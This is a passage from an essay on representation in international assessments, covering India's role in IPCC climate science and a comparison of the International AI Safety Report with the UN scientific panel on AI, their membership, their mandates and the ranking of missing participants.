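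A mistake of that size could have affected policy. Governments were beginning to argue over who should cut emissions, and many people in developing countries objected to treating methane from subsistence farming like carbon dioxide from cars. The Indian government paid for the early work and had an interest in a low figure, so others had reason to check the result. But according to Kandlikar and Sagar, researchers abroad largely ignored it, and hardly anyone published a defence or rebuttal.

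The episode shows that outsiders can be badly wrong about a country, but it is weaker evidence that seats on a panel matter. The high estimate came from an American agency, not from an international assessment that had excluded Indians. Challenging it took field measurements, which an Indian member of a review panel could not have produced by reading the literature. Once the measurements existed, such a member could have made sure that the panel discussed them.

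Kandlikar and Sagar also show that a seat can achieve little without resources. One leading Indian expert on the monsoon was an IPCC lead author, but he tried for five years without success to get a computer costing about $10,000 for his research. He and his students shared eight machines with the rest of an institution of 3,500 people. A single official in the environment ministry handled all IPCC business along with other work, so the IPCC sometimes failed to reach qualified Indians.

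#### Do governments ignore reports that their experts did not write?

In *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), Ronald Mitchell, William Clark and colleagues compared cases in which assessments did and did not influence governments. Like Cash and colleagues, they concluded that influence depends on relevance, credibility and legitimacy, and they argued that taking part in an assessment can help audiences see those qualities in it. Clark and others worked on both studies, and Kandlikar and Sagar's study came from the same Harvard project as the 2006 book, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

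India fits the theory only partly. Kandlikar and Sagar heard from Indian researchers that contributions from poorer countries did not really shape the IPCC's reports, and warned that this could damage the reports' standing in such countries. *Climate Change Research and Analysis in India* (Sagar 1999) presents a later version of the study, which drew on detailed interviews. But India was going through an economic crisis and major reforms at the time. The government had little attention to spare for climate change, so it might have neglected the reports even if many more Indians had helped write them.

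India also had considerable political influence despite its small part in the science. *India's Position on Climate Change from Rio to Kyoto* (Jacobsen, 1998) found that Indian delegations were crucial in getting the UN climate treaty to acknowledge rich countries' large share of past emissions. Domestic research seems to have helped. Down To Earth's *Heads or tails* reports that the government became concerned about climate change after the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian campaign group, disputed an American calculation that held developing countries responsible for emissions. The magazine has close ties to the centre, so it may exaggerate the effect. Still, the story suggests a government can get useful evidence from domestic researchers without a place on an international panel.

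Morse and colleagues hoped that a right to amend the UN panel's reports would win governments' support. The United States had a chance to comment on the safety report and still refused to back it, which suggests that a chance to comment is not enough. Nobody knows whether a right to amend the report would have changed that decision.

#### The dispute over fairness in climate scenarios

A more recent dispute shows how hard it is to correct a whole body of research from inside an assessment. The IPCC reviews scenarios, which are calculations of how the world could limit warming. Many scientists from the global south object that these scenarios put too much of the burden on poorer countries and assume that the gap in living standards between north and south will continue.

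Suppose a scenario meets a temperature target while the average person in Mali still uses a fifth as much energy as the average German in 2050. The arithmetic could be correct, but the target looks affordable partly because Malians stay poor. A reader who sees only the total cost would not know this. If Mali caught up in the scenario, other countries would have to cut emissions faster, or the world would need more clean energy.

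In a 2024 interview with African Arguments, IPCC chair Jim Skea replied to the critics that the IPCC assesses published research and does not model emission cuts itself. He attributed the continuing gap largely to the social and economic assumptions that researchers feed into the models, not to the models themselves.

Skea is right that new authors cannot review scenarios that nobody has produced. Fairer scenarios would require modelling groups to change their assumptions, or funders to support groups in the global south. But the IPCC still bears responsibility, since its authors decide which assumptions to point out and how prominently. Some of them also built the scenarios under review. Skea had acknowledged that this overlap was especially noticeable for scenarios, and said governments and the working groups could deal with it when setting the outlines and choosing authors.

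A scenario researcher may regard an assumption as a technical default, while a colleague from Mali sees it as a decision about Mali's future. The colleague is more likely to ask for the summary to mention it. The effect is modest, but it could change what a minister takes from the report.

#### Languages that AI assessments can miss

The evidence on AI is more recent and less complete. More than 7,000 languages exist, and AI works well in only a small fraction of them. The UN panel reports that over 1,000 others already have the digital and social foundations for better AI, but developers do not serve them. Recent studies also suggest that the performance gap between the dominant languages and the rest is not closing.

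Its most alarming example is machine translation of Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Translations have changed "smallpox" to "syphilis" and, in information given to patients, intravenous antibiotics to intravenous insecticides. A reviewer who tested the same system only in English, French and Chinese could have concluded that it was ready for hospital use.

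The UN panel's list of references suggests that members influence its text by bringing in research they know. The panel takes its figures on the world's languages from a 2026 paper co-written by Anna Korhonen, its Finnish member, and cites work on African languages led by Tuka Alhanai, its member from the United Arab Emirates. In both cases, though, what mattered was the subject they studied, and neither comes from a country where people mainly speak the neglected languages.

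This weakens the case for judging a panel by nationality alone. A search for people who study underserved languages might have found both researchers without considering their nationality. But a panel whose members have all worked only in English might not think to make that search.

Changing who sits on an assessment panel cannot make up for missing studies. The UN panel warns that economic policy based on current evidence may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. Surveying farmers, street traders and home workers in those places would cost far more than adding a few seats.

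### Do members or mandates decide the topics?

The members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI come from far more countries than the safety report's writers do, which makes it tempting to compare the two assessments. The table compares the topics in their 2026 reports, using the contents pages and the seven areas that the panel lists on its website.

| Topic | Safety report | UN panel |
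|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation, loss of control, jobs | Covered in detail | Covered more briefly |
| How companies manage risks | A chapter of about 50 pages | Part of a short section |
| Benefits for health, education and farming | Mentioned | A section |
| Environmental effects | Excluded | Covered |
| Bias and privacy | Excluded | Covered |
| Languages and cultures, children's rights | No section | Covered |

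The shared topics are important. Specialists at the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought the two reports were helping governments converge on a common list of risks. The other topics fit the idea that a more diverse panel looks beyond the most advanced systems.

But the panels also had different instructions. The UN panel had a broad mandate from the General Assembly, while Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 safety report to emerging risks. Forty people from forty countries would probably also have written little about farming if asked to assess emerging risks.

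The safety report's history shows how much the instructions matter. After the first edition, the report dropped topics such as bias and the environment. A change in country representation cannot explain this, because the chair stayed the same and the countries on the advisory panel hardly changed. The writing team did change, but Bengio and colleagues attribute the omissions to the decision to narrow the scope.

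Membership may still matter, because members can influence the instructions. Bengio narrowed the scope after consulting others, and a different chair might have kept the environment and dropped biological weapons. At the UN, the governments that asked for a broad mandate also asked for a geographically balanced panel. Two reports are too few to separate the effect of membership from the effect of the instructions.

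The two reports are also not independent. Bengio helped lead both. Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the safety report. The UN panel cites the safety report several times, and both describe the policymaker's problem as an "evidence dilemma". Some of their agreement may come from shared members and sources.

A better test would give the same question and instructions to two panels with different memberships. For example, one could consist mainly of researchers at Western universities and the other of researchers from all five UN regions. If both had three months to assess AI in hospitals, an outsider could compare which studies they cited, which harms they found and where they disagreed. The test would cost little compared with the decisions such reports are meant to inform.

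### Ranking the absences by purpose

Which absence matters most depends on a body's purpose. The table ranks absences for three purposes, with 1 as the most damaging. "Wide adoption" means that many governments put common rules into practice. The ranking is a judgement based on the evidence above, and the top places are more certain than the order below them.

| Absence | Binding developers of advanced AI | Complete evidence | Wide adoption |
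|---|---|---|---|
| A leading AI state, from a forum | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Its experts, from an assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Countries with little AI industry, from a forum | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Their experts, from an assessment | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The absence of the United States would almost certainly do the most to weaken a rule meant to bind developers, because even an agreement among all other states would cover only a quarter of the computing power. The absence of the leading states' experts would matter second most, because inspectors would need to know how the newest systems work. The absence of Bolivia or Malawi would hardly affect such a rule, unless developers began moving their data centres there.

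The ranking is less clear when the goal is complete evidence. A report without any American or Chinese experts would be weak on the most advanced systems, and for a narrow study of those systems I would swap the first two places if the ranking allowed it. But published research and experts in Canada or Britain could make up part of that loss, whereas far fewer people could supply what a Tigrinya-speaking doctor knows about a dangerous translation. Attendance at a forum matters less for this goal, although the UN panel has promised to take account of the Global Dialogue, so a minister could at least ask the panel to investigate a neglected problem.

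Wide adoption of the rules depends most on the governments that would have to apply them, and most of these are in countries with little AI industry. It depends next on the leading AI states, because their companies supply the products and because other governments may not bother to regulate if the two largest producers refuse. The absence of experts matters less, since India's example suggests that a government can take a strong position with few of its scientists on the international panel.

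The most serious objection to this ranking is that it takes the purpose as given, although choosing the purpose is one of the main reasons to want a seat. When the UN asked for priorities before the Global Dialogue, governments as a group put capacity-building first. If the UN had asked only the United States and China, they might have chosen to prevent accidents or to protect their lead. The ranking would then have shown, correctly, that the other 191 states were not needed for that purpose, but they would never have had the chance to propose a different one. Measuring influence by computing power has the same flaw, because it gives the most weight to the states that already have the most of it.

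All states could choose the aims of AI governance, and a smaller group could carry them out. For example, the General Assembly could make preventing AI-assisted attacks on hospitals a priority, and the United States and China could then agree on how to test whether their companies' models can assist such attacks. This would give Malawi a say in the aim without requiring it to inspect AI laboratories. It would not work if the United States rejected the aim, because other states could not test American companies' models without its help, even if they outvoted it.
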